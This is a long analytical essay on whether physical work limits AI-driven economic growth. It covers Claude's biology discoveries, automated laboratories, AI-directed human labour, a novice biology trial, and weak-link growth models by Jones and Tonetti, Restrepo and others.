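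An Anthropic announcement in September 2026 raised a similar question about what the company had found. Anthropic said in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its new biology laboratory had made the discovery with "only high-level direction from our scientists". They had asked Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 copies of Claude searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked 20 for closer study. Anthropic estimated that this work would take an expert weeks or months.

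One copy found short, regularly repeated stretches of DNA beside one of these genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a natural bacterial defence system. Human scientists did all the laboratory experiments, so this was not an AI-run laboratory in the sense used here.

The experiments established much less than the comparison with CRISPR suggests. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, Anthropic's team reanalysed data from a 2022 experiment on infected bacteria and found that the repeats produced many small RNAs. The team also found small RNAs after putting the repeats into *E. coli*. But it didn't show that the supposed enzyme is active or uses these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system does. Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council that it might be a new gene-editing mechanism, but called the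 finding preliminary.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had already made "essentially the same finding", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, drawing on the New York Times, reports that he first saw the enzymes in 2022. His group identified the RNAs more than a year before the announcement, using the same 2022 data. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and a manuscript on the enzymes to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used the drafts to train later models.

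Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists have no access to them, and that it knew of no published description of the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Two groups searching the same public data could easily find the same pattern independently. Outsiders can't verify whether that happened here, because they can't inspect the model's training data.

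Even if Claude found the pattern independently, the case is weak evidence that AI can speed up biology as a whole. Claude greatly sped up the search, which was the part that needed no laboratory. Mestre's group had studied the system for four years, and the system's function is still unknown. To find it, someone has to make the enzyme and test what it does with candidate RNAs.

Another Anthropic project required more of this laboratory work. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026), based on a report in Science, describes a search for vaults, which are hollow, barrel-shaped protein particles in animal and plant cells. With Claude's help, researchers searched a database of 15 billion proteins and found relatives of the main vault protein in 29 major groups of bacteria and in viruses that infect bacteria. They then put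 candidate genes into *E. coli*. According to Anthropic, fifteen yielded protein that the researchers could purify, and seven of those formed vault-like particles. The team also worked out the three-dimensional structure of one.

Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, told Science that earlier research had already pointed to such proteins in bacteria. He thought the real advance was the experimental proof that the particles form. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults in the 1980s and had recently become an adviser to the project, found it hard to say how much credit belongs to Claude and how much to Anthropic's money. Like the enzyme result, the work is a preprint that independent experts haven't reviewed, and it doesn't establish what vaults do.

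### Which experiments suit the method

Ginkgo's task was close to ideal for an AI-run laboratory. Each test was tiny and took less than a day, and hundreds fitted on one plate. An instrument could read each result as a single number from the brightness of a well. A bad mixture wasted a few drops of liquid and harmed nobody. Many problems in biotechnology are similar, such as improving an enzyme or a growth medium, or making an antibody bind more tightly to its target. AI-run laboratories could make progress on many of them at once.

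The method loses most of its advantage when an experiment is slow, because a model that learns from results can update only as often as results arrive. A mouse lives for two to three years, so six rounds of a mouse lifespan study would take 12 to 18 years. The laboratory could test more treatments in each round, but only by keeping more mice. Tissues and animals also vary much more than a chemical mixture and need more skilled handling, and tests on them rarely produce a single number. One of Anthropic's October projects shows the slower pace. The sole employee of Mithril Medicine, a company working on two rare muscle diseases, used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories. He went from an idea to promising results in mice in under 18 months, but trials in people can't start before late 2028.

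Flexibility is a separate problem. For its *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, interviewed experts on AI and biology until early April 2026. The report concludes that laboratory automation is progressing but hasn't brought the transformative changes some people expected. The experts called cloud laboratories largely "monomodular", meaning that they can automate particular workflows but can't switch between tasks as a human researcher does. NTI sees a significant constraint in the gap between what AI can compute and what laboratories can physically do.

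Results since then fit this judgement. BigHat's laboratory ran one kind of workflow, and people did the experiments on Anthropic's enzyme. Part of the obstacle is dexterity, as in robotics generally, because robots have to handle unfamiliar containers and delicate samples. A laboratory can avoid some of this difficulty by using standard plates and fixed instruments, but engineers then have to adapt each new kind of experiment to the equipment. AI might take over some of this work, because writing a robot's protocol is a cognitive task. Ginkgo chose to leave it to people so that GPT-5 could focus on designing mixtures, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-5 could have done it. According to The Insider, Anthropic is studying whether AI can control laboratory robots with little human involvement.

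NTI expects larger changes within two to five years, from laboratories that design molecules, test them and retrain the AI on the results in a continuous automated cycle. It thinks that gains could then compound quickly and that users might no longer need laboratory expertise. Its forecast is most plausible for molecules that can be tested quickly, because each cycle could take days and produce thousands of measurements to train on. A cycle that included animal tests would take far longer and give the AI far less data to learn from.

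## People working under AI direction as a substitute for robots

In some of these laboratory projects, such as Red Queen Bio's work with GPT-5, people already did the physical work for the AI. The doubters' third premise includes the claim that people working this way can't make up for missing robots on a large scale. Their case depends heavily on this claim, because the world already has billions of human hands, which are far more dexterous than any robot's.

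### What AI-directed labour would look like

AI-directed labour means people doing physical work under detailed instructions from an AI system. A woman repairing a boiler, for example, might wear a camera and an earpiece. The AI would identify the boiler model, tell her which panel to remove and which part to test, and warn her if she reached for the wrong valve. She would supply the grip and sense of touch that robots lack.

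*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note for the organisation Forethought, extends this to whole workplaces. Phones or other sensors would give the AI a continuous record of what everyone was doing. Besides advising each worker, it could use the record to reorganise a factory or adjust a building project's schedule when one crew fell behind. Davidson and Hadshar expect this stage to come before robots can replace manual workers, because it requires only cognitive advances. AI direction could in principle spread quickly, though regulation and people's ability to adapt would affect the pace.

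Some scientists already want a mild version of AI direction. One of those interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) ran live experiments with rats, which meant monitoring recordings, presenting stimuli on time, cleaning the arena and watching for equipment faults all at once. Another imagined a voice-activated system throughout a cell biology laboratory that could detect an incubator door left open in an empty room and alert someone elsewhere. But he wanted a system he could ask questions while he worked, which is very different from taking orders from it.

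### Forethought's tenfold estimate

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI-directed labour could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three factors and round the result, 12, down to 10.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 | The best manual workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
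| More manual workers | about 2 | People in cognitive jobs move to physical ones |

They call the note rough and say they are uncertain about all three figures.

The first factor is based on two studies in which the standard deviation of workers' output was about 20% and 30% of the average. A worker three standard deviations above the average therefore produces 1.6 to 1.9 times the average. If output follows a normal distribution, as Davidson and Hadshar assume, only about one worker in 700 does that well. To double output, AI would have to raise the typical worker slightly above that level. Raising every below-average worker to the average would increase output by only 8 to 12%.

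The size of the gain depends on why the best workers are better. AI can teach workers a more efficient order of steps, but it can't give them strength or 20 years of practice. Assuming a normal distribution may also understate the gap between the best and average workers in some jobs. An excellent repairer might be many times as productive as an average one because finding the fault is most of the work, whereas on many production lines the machines set the pace for everyone.

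Davidson and Hadshar also cite the pay of US labourers, which ranges from $13 to $26 an hour. But pay reflects local living costs, danger, seniority and union agreements as well as skill. Pay gaps between countries are far wider, and the estimate could be too low for poor countries. A company there might use AI instruction to make unskilled workers much more productive, though AI alone wouldn't give it reliable electricity or modern machines.

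The first two factors probably overlap, since well-run firms are productive partly because they hire and train good workers. If the gap between firms already includes the whole gain from better workers, the two factors together give 3, not 6. Top firms also tend to have better equipment, which AI advice doesn't supply. Davidson and Hadshar partly allow for this by using firms two standard deviations above the average instead of three. This gives a range of 1.7 to 3.7, so their choice of 3 is towards the upper end.

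The third factor would be 2 only if as many people moved into physical work as already do it. If the 34% of US job tasks that Barnett classed as remote take up 34% of working time, moving all of that time to physical work would raise physical labour from 66% to 100% of working time, or to about 1.5 times its current level. The newcomers would also need tools, vehicles and space, and many would be slower than existing workers.

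If the first two factors together multiply output by 3 and the third multiplies it by 1.5, output would rise 4.5-fold. Spread over ten years, that would mean growth of about 16% a year in physical output, and a tenfold rise would mean about 26%. If the whole economy grew at the same rate, either figure would far exceed Ramani and Wang's 3% threshold. But the gain happens only once, so growth wouldn't keep accelerating as they required. Davidson and Hadshar agree that there is a limit to how efficiently people can work, and expect further growth to come from robots that build more robots.

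### Knowledge that nobody has written down

AI can direct people only if it knows what they should do, and much of that knowledge is tacit. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a particular problem on a particular machine.

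Cotra's first reply was that companies would already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating those employees' work would be profitable. Lee wasn't sure it would be, since a factory that ran no faster without people would save only their wages. Cotra answered that the larger profit would come from building more factories, because AI companies' demand was already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but suggested that the difficulty of transferring tacit knowledge might be the main obstacle to building them in America.

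She also replies that AI may become good at learning unfamiliar jobs. It could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee's example is a stronger objection to self-sufficient AI than to AI-directed labour. While the technicians are still at work, a company can film them and ask them questions. Cameras would soon record the settings they use every day, but might take years to record how they deal with a rare fault. Trial and error also uses factory time and spoils material, however fast the AI thinks. The need for tacit knowledge therefore seems more likely to add cost and delay than to be a permanent barrier, provided companies start recording before their experts leave.

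Researchers have tested AI guidance on a smaller task, spin-coating, in which a technician puts liquid on a silicon wafer and spins the wafer to spread the liquid into a thin, even film. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing*, had novices try it in a Harvard cleanroom. Those who had only the operating manual either failed to make a continuous film or made one far from the target thickness. Those guided by an AI system called APEX reached the target range on their first attempt.

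APEX uses mixed-reality goggles that overlay instructions on the wearer's view of the room. An expert first does the job while the system records video and, optionally, hand and eye movements. The system matches this recording to each written step. When a novice does the job, AI models describe what the camera sees, identify the current step, and display the next action or a warning. During one etching procedure, APEX detected that someone had entered 100 watts for 10 seconds instead of 50 watts for 30 seconds. It detected four selected kinds of error with an average accuracy of 96%.

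The result supports Cotra's first reply, since the recordings captured some of what the manual left out. But not every failure was due to tacit knowledge. In the etching test, novices with only a manual often hesitated or did steps out of order, which suggests they had trouble following written instructions. Lin and colleagues compared APEX with a manual, not a human teacher, so an experienced colleague might have helped just as much. The tests involved only a few novices, and the paper doesn't describe assigning them to groups at random. Several of its authors work for a company that helped develop the goggles' software, and the senior author co-founded a company called AIScientists.

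### A randomised trial with novices

The best evidence on AI as an instructor comes from a much larger biosecurity experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI chatbots help untrained people do difficult laboratory work. They randomly divided 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use the internet without AI tools, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and the scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

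The main test was a sequence of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people succeeded that this comparison alone is weak evidence of whether AI helped. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without.

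They then combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This range includes no effect and some harm, but makes a very large benefit unlikely. The AI group also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the other group.

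AI seemed to help most with routine procedures. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, reports that 69% of the AI group kept human cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the other group. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. On a task that required choosing the right pieces of DNA, 16% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 18% of the other group. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, so part of the problem was cognitive, and better models might correct it.

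The models had looked much stronger on written tests. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI beat both novices with only the internet and experts on computer-based biology tasks. A test question usually describes the problem in technical terms, whereas a novice at the bench may not realise that anything is wrong. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to hold and move things.

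But the trial didn't test AI direction of the kind Davidson and Hadshar describe. The AI answered participants' questions but didn't watch them, interrupt them or decide what they should do next. Participants received safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI, but no laboratory teaching. They had to find their own procedures and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They spent at most 156 hours in the laboratory, or about a month of full-time work. The results can't show how well experienced technicians would do with AI guidance, or how much novices would gain from the models of late 2026.

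### Guidance that watches the worker

More recent systems try to fix some of these problems by letting the AI see the work. *LabOS* (Cong, Smerkous et al., 2025) describes smart glasses that film a scientist's hands, display each step and warn of mistakes. The researchers tested general AI models on more than 200 laboratory videos, with experts scoring the answers out of five. The best model scored 2.86 at reconstructing the procedure, and leading models scored only about 2 at spotting errors. The researchers then trained a specialised model on laboratory videos, and it detected errors with over 90% accuracy on recordings held back from training. Those recordings came from the same collections as the training videos, so accuracy could be lower in an unfamiliar laboratory. The system also consults the model only every 5 to 10 seconds, so it can notice that a sample has been left too long but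 may miss a brief slip of the hand.

Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* reports on an early pilot in which junior scientists trained with LabOS for a week and then carried out a procedure that increases the amount of a protein in cells. Le Cong, one of the system's developers, said their results were identical to experts' results. Kourosh Darvish, a University of Toronto scientist who wasn't involved, called the work promising but said the field needs common standards and validation. The team has since adapted the system to help surgeons with anatomy and tool alignment.

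Newer models still write instructions that novices struggle to follow. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (September 2026) tested how well people could act on requests for help written by AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. People with reference information succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 58% for novices. Requests written by people didn't reliably give novices everything they needed either. The AI's requests were fixed texts, and a system that could watch the person work might notice and correct misunderstandings.

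Together, these studies make it plausible that AI could quickly train people to carry out well-defined procedures, especially if it can watch them work and has recordings of experts. There is much less evidence that AI could double the output of people who already know their jobs, since most of the studies measured whether novices could complete a task at all. A more informative trial would give paid workers a live AI guide for several months and compare their output with that of similar workers under a good human supervisor.

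### Whether people would agree to it, and how many AI would need

Lee thinks and hopes that people wouldn't put up with wearing cameras and earpieces that told them exactly what to do. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that higher productivity could reduce workers' freedom. People might accept close direction for a few weeks while learning a trade but resent it if it were permanent. Their pay would also affect whether they accepted it. Davidson and Hadshar think wages for physical work might rise once AI has taken over cognitive jobs, but they are unsure because many more people would be looking for it.

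In laboratory biology, even willing workers with good AI guidance would speed up only the handling in each project, though more workers could run more projects at once. In the hypothetical 100-day project, 70 days would remain if AI made the thinking instant. Technicians who did all the handling twice as fast would cut those 70 days to 55.

AI-directed labour can't make AI self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, because AI would still need people, but it could let AI rely on fewer and less skilled people. Cotra asked Lee whether an AI population with millions of robots might need only thousands of unskilled people under its direction. Lee thought it would take far more, probably tens of millions, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. If a Chilean mine needs a person for the 1% of work its robots can't do, that person has to be in Chile. Climbing telephone poles and threading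 cables through crawl spaces also require someone on site. This dispersal matters less while the current workforce is available, since people already live near the mines and cables.

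## How much unautomated physical work holds back economic growth

Economists have estimated how much a few tasks that still needed people would hold back growth in an economy where AI did most of the rest. Their answers range from about a fifth more output to growth that accelerates without limit. Most of the difference comes from their assumptions about how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and when machines will take over the last tasks.

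### Production with weak links

Economists often illustrate the idea that output depends on the scarcest step with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed. The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this idea to poor countries long before he applied it to AI. *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (Jones, 2010) used it to help explain why income per person is more than 50 times higher in the richest countries than in the poorest.

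Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, describe the economy as a set of tasks that all contribute to output. If Y is total output, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task, one way to write their formula is:

1/Yʳ = a₁/Y₁ʳ + a₂/Y₂ʳ + …, where r = (1 − σ)/σ

The a's weight each task by its importance, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is below 1, r is positive, so doing more of a task shrinks its term on the right and output rises. But that term can't shrink below zero, and the terms for the other tasks remain, so output has a ceiling however abundant the first task becomes. Near σ = 0, people need the tasks in fixed proportions, as with Ramani and Wang's think-pieces and buildings. At σ = 1 the ceiling disappears, and one infinitely productive task would make output infinite.

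Suppose AI makes a group of tasks infinitely productive, and those tasks used to account for a share s of all costs. In a competitive market, a task's share of costs equals its share of the sum on the right. The group's term falls to zero, which leaves 1 − s of the sum, so output rises by a factor of:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table gives this factor for three groups of tasks.

| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | Cognitive work (one third of GDP) | 95% of all work |
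|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. With that value, unlimited free software would add less than 1% to GDP. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, and they suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work. Unlimited cognitive work would then raise output by only about 19% (their paper gives 18%), because the rest of the economy would be no more productive than before. The result depends heavily on σ. Barnett estimates that remote work could double GDP or raise it more than tenfold; to get those results from the same formula, σ would have to be about 0.63 or 0.85, respectively.

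### What happens when workers change jobs

With fixed proportions (σ = 0), the formula gives no gain, yet output nearly doubled in Ramani and Wang's model economy. It grew because writers became builders, whereas Jones and Tonetti's calculation keeps every worker and machine on the same tasks. If AI took over cognitive work, many of the people who did it would look for physical jobs.

Jones and Tonetti don't work out this case, but their formula can be applied to it. Suppose capital, cognitive labour and physical labour each account for a third of costs, σ is 0.3, and all the cognitive workers move to physical jobs, which doubles the physical workforce. Before the change, the sum on the right is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1. Afterwards, the cognitive term is zero and the physical term is (1/3)/2^(7/3), or about 0.066. The sum falls to about 0.40, and output rises to 1.48 times its old level, compared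 with 1.19 if the workers stay idle. Spread over ten years, a 48% gain would add about 4 percentage points a year to growth. The example is generous in assuming that former office workers are as skilled as the builders and mechanics they join.

At that point machinery is scarcer than workers. Even an unlimited supply of physical workers would raise the factor only to 1.60, but doubling both the capital stock and the workforce would raise it to 2.38. Doubling capital within ten years would require investing roughly 30% of output at first, compared with 20% in Jones and Tonetti's model. The shortage of machinery would also limit AI-directed labour.

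Wages would show which input was scarce. In this example, physical workers' pay rises by almost 80% if nobody changes jobs and falls by more than 60% if everyone does. Davidson and Hadshar are therefore reasonable to be uncertain about wages for physical work, since they depend on how many people retrain. Rapidly rising pay for electricians and plumbers would suggest that a shortage of human physical labor was limiting growth.

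### Evidence on the elasticity

Jones and Tonetti base their value of σ mainly on studies of how easily businesses replace labour with capital. A 2022 review of these studies by Gechert and colleagues favoured an average of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also cite two papers that found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits because businesses respond to expensive labour partly by giving machines new tasks, whereas σ describes how they respond if the division of tasks stays the same.

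Computers provide a second kind of evidence. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desk computer is now roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. The share of US business income that went to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share would have kept growing as computing became cheaper.

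In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) finds weak links within single jobs too. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their work.

None of this evidence compares cognitive tasks with physical ones. Cognitive work can sometimes replace physical work, as when a video call replaces a journey or a better design needs fewer parts. The evidence makes a σ of 1 or more unlikely for the economy as a whole. It doesn't show whether σ is nearer 0.3 or 0.5, and the gain from unlimited cognitive work is more than twice as large at 0.5 as at 0.3.

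### From past automation to future growth

The calculations so far compare two fixed states of the economy. To forecast growth over time, Jones and Tonetti first estimated how much automation had contributed to past growth. Total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by 1.2% a year in US private business between 1950 and 2023. They calculate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

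If businesses had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth, even if machines had kept improving, because the tasks left to people would have held back the rest. Much of the work that machines have taken over was physical, such as threshing grain and welding cars, so history doesn't suggest that physical work in general resists automation, only that some of it has taken longer to automate.

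The measure of automation is the weak point of this accounting. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how automated each one was in different years. ChatGPT put the automated share at about a third in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation actually advanced half as fast, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and most of the result disappears.

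Their forecasting model contains a feedback loop. Output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, which raises output again. Jones and Tonetti ran it with two sets of numbers:

- **AI continues past patterns.** Machines keep their 3.6-point lead. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.
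- **The whole economy behaves like computing.** Machines improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. If machines eventually take over every task, income becomes infinite around 2060.

Infinite income is impossible, of course. The model has no land, energy or raw materials, and these would slow growth long before then.

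Whether growth explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which is roughly:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

Here x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is the yearly improvement in people's own work, and 3% is total growth today, including population growth. Growth explodes when Φ is above 1. With σ = 0.3, Φ is about 1 if x is 1.7%, the figure for business as a whole, and about 2 if x is 4%, the figure for computing. The value for business as a whole is so close to the threshold that the economy could be on either side of it if the data are slightly wrong. Near the threshold, though, growth accelerates so slowly that the difference would take generations to appear.

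Jones and Tonetti also modeled a case in which people permanently do 3% of tasks. Growth then eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. These last tasks make no visible difference for 75 years if AI continues past patterns, but if the economy behaves like computing, they determine whether growth explodes around 2060 or slows down again.

These figures are still changing. Jones and Tonetti put the income gain by 2060 at 19% in January 2026, then lowered it to 13% in March. Balsinde, in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarises a talk they gave in February, in which infinite income was about two centuries away even if machines eventually did everything. In slides from May, Jones puts the 2060 gain at about 15% and has growth in the computing scenario reaching 13% by 2040, instead of just under 10%. In every version, growth accelerates slowly in the scenario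 based on past patterns and quickly in the one based on computing, so the choice of scenario matters more than the revisions.

Physical work accounts for only part of the drag on growth in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, which measure the effect of all the work that machines can't yet do. Their weak links are not mainly physical. The tasks they expect people to keep for several decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten classroom, negotiating a delicate business deal, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Of these, only the rewiring is mainly skilled manual work in an awkward place. Jones also notes that people still have to decide which matrix to invert, even though computers can do the inversion very quickly.

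### Restrepo's opposite result

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) concludes that machines will eventually do all the work that growth depends on. In his model, people or computers can do each task, and replacing an hour of human work takes α units of computing, where α varies by task. He assumes that AI can eventually do every task at some finite α and that the supply of computing grows without limit.

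He calls a task a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless the economy does ever more of that task or an extra unit of it becomes ever more valuable. Suppose only people did one bottleneck task. As computing power grew, the economy would produce more of everything else, and an extra hour of the human task would become ever more valuable. The computing needed to automate that hour would stay the same, so automating it would eventually be worthwhile. The same reasoning applies to every bottleneck. Once all of them are automated, output grows as fast as computing power, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

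Automated science would raise growth further. If computing power grows at rate g, output grows at g × (1 + 1/β), where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With g at 20% a year and β at 3, output would grow by about 27% a year. Growth doesn't explode in this model because it depends on how fast the economy adds computing power.

Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machines a physical task requires, and he uses "computing" to mean a bundle of computing power and energy. Skeptics who think machines will never manage certain essential tasks can reject that assumption, and his conclusion with it. He also gives no dates. In the long run, his model resembles Jones and Tonetti's case in which machines eventually do everything, so the two papers differ mainly over the transition. Restrepo discloses that he has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since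 May 2025.

He describes two ways the transition could go. If computing power is scarce, businesses automate a task gradually as computing becomes cheap enough. If computing is plentiful but no AI system can do the job yet, they automate the task as soon as one can. Plumbing looks more like the second case. Plumbers could earn a growing premium for years while other work became cheap, then lose it suddenly when a capable robot arrived.

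Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that computing will grow as Restrepo assumes. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. The parallel chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Even a task that AI can do may not be worth automating. They cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision could already handle, in which people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Scarce materials such as rare earths could also hold back growth after AI had replaced all human labour.

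One argument for optimism is that growth may not require AI to do every task, only enough of them for output to keep rising. A few unautomated physical tasks would then be no obstacle, as long as the economy could expand without them.

### A 92-year delay

Bara assumes that Restrepo's physical tasks take far more computation to automate than cognitive ones. In his numerical example, automating an hour of cognitive work takes 10¹⁴ computing operations, and automating an hour of physical work takes 10²¹. The world has a billion hours of labour a year and starts with 10²² operations a year, a supply that grows by about 22% annually. Automating a billion hours of physical work a year takes 10³⁰ operations a year, which the world reaches after 92 years.

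Two of these inputs are far from realistic, and correcting them moves the answer in opposite directions. Bara's introduction puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² operations per second, but the example uses 10²² per year. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the example starts with far too little computing. It also starts with too little physical work, because a billion hours is a year's work for only 500,000 people. The table shows how the 92 years changes if the world instead has a billion physical workers, each working 2,000 hours a year.

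| Change to Bara's example | Years until machines could do the physical work |
|---|---|
| None | 92 |
| Computing measured per second | 6 |
| A billion physical workers | 130 |
| Both corrections | 44 |
| Both, with computing growing 50% a year | 22 |

The 50% in the last row is roughly the growth in world computing since 2007 that Restrepo's figures imply. Bara's estimate of the computing needed for physical work is also doubtful. It comes to about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, nearly 30 times the top of Erdil's range for a whole human brain. These inputs are too uncertain for the 92 years to serve as a forecast.

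Predicting when work will be automated from computing power has a more basic problem. More computing power would help a model like GPT-6 Astra control a robot without long pauses, but it would not by itself provide touch sensors, recordings of skilled work or hands that don't overheat.

Bara also considers physical tasks that machines can never do. His main result is that people then keep a lasting share of income, but he gets it by setting σ at 1, where there is no ceiling on output. If physical work has a weight of one half and computing grows by 20% a year, output in his model grows by about 10% a year while people still do all the physical work. That passes Ramani and Wang's 3% threshold for transformative growth, but doesn't meet their requirement that growth keep accelerating. Bara's model therefore supports the view that physical workers will keep their income, but not that they will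 hold back growth.

### Replies to the weak-link models

Critics of the weak-link models mostly accept the arithmetic but object to how the models treat the remaining tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that Jones and Tonetti assume a single stock of ideas that improves work on every task in a fixed pattern. In practice, inventors pursue the most profitable problems. If wiring became the main obstacle to growth, anyone who built a robot electrician could make a fortune.

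*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) formalizes this argument with a model in which machines improve at a task as they collect data on it. When σ is 1 or below, investment shifts towards the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps advancing. When tasks can easily replace one another, investment may instead go to tasks that already have plenty of data, and automation can stall. A low σ therefore makes a bottleneck hold back growth more, but it also makes removing the bottleneck more profitable. Figure's effort to collect household video on a huge scale fits this pattern.

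But inventors have always had this incentive. Jones and Tonetti took their rate of automation from decades in which companies were already trying to replace their most expensive labour. Aiming research at bottlenecks would speed growth beyond their forecast only if AI made such research more productive than before. Coey thinks it will, because AI can help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

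Coey also proposes adding digital workers as a third way to do a task, besides people and ordinary machines. Companies could invest to expand this workforce faster than the human one grows. The same equation would work for robots. But Jones and Tonetti's machines can already multiply through investment, and they are limited by how badly they do the last tasks. A new kind of worker changes the forecast only if it does those tasks well. Software agents might manage the business negotiation, but the rewiring would still need a robot.

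In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a machine or a person does each task, and better computers don't make people better at their tasks. Coey suggests that people and machines may do bottleneck tasks together. AI-directed labour is one example, and a model that left it out would understate growth by an unknown amount. Coey admits that such changes are far easier to propose than to model.

Businesses can also redesign a task or eliminate it. Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing the same task, as when farmers till the soil first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and then with a satellite-guided tractor. They don't allow for eliminating a task, as a builder does with on-site wiring when a factory delivers prewired walls. When σ is low, removing the slowest task can raise output more than improving all the fast ones.

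A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor argues that the economy can expand without automating many of the tasks on Jones and Tonetti's list, such as dementia care and professional sport, because building more factories doesn't depend on them. This is plausible for industrial output, but GDP measures whatever people choose to buy. Thompson and colleagues note that people spend more of their money on healthcare, education and entertainment as they become richer. If humans rather than machines continued to provide most of these services, the services would take up a growing share of GDP and hold back its growth, even as the number of factories increased.

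The blogger expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest scenario. He attributes nearly all of this difference to when robots will match a typical person at general labour. He expects this around 2030, but reads Jones's slower scenario as implying the 2040s or later. He thinks that after 2030 the weak links will be things like energy, and the value of σ for human tasks will no longer matter much.

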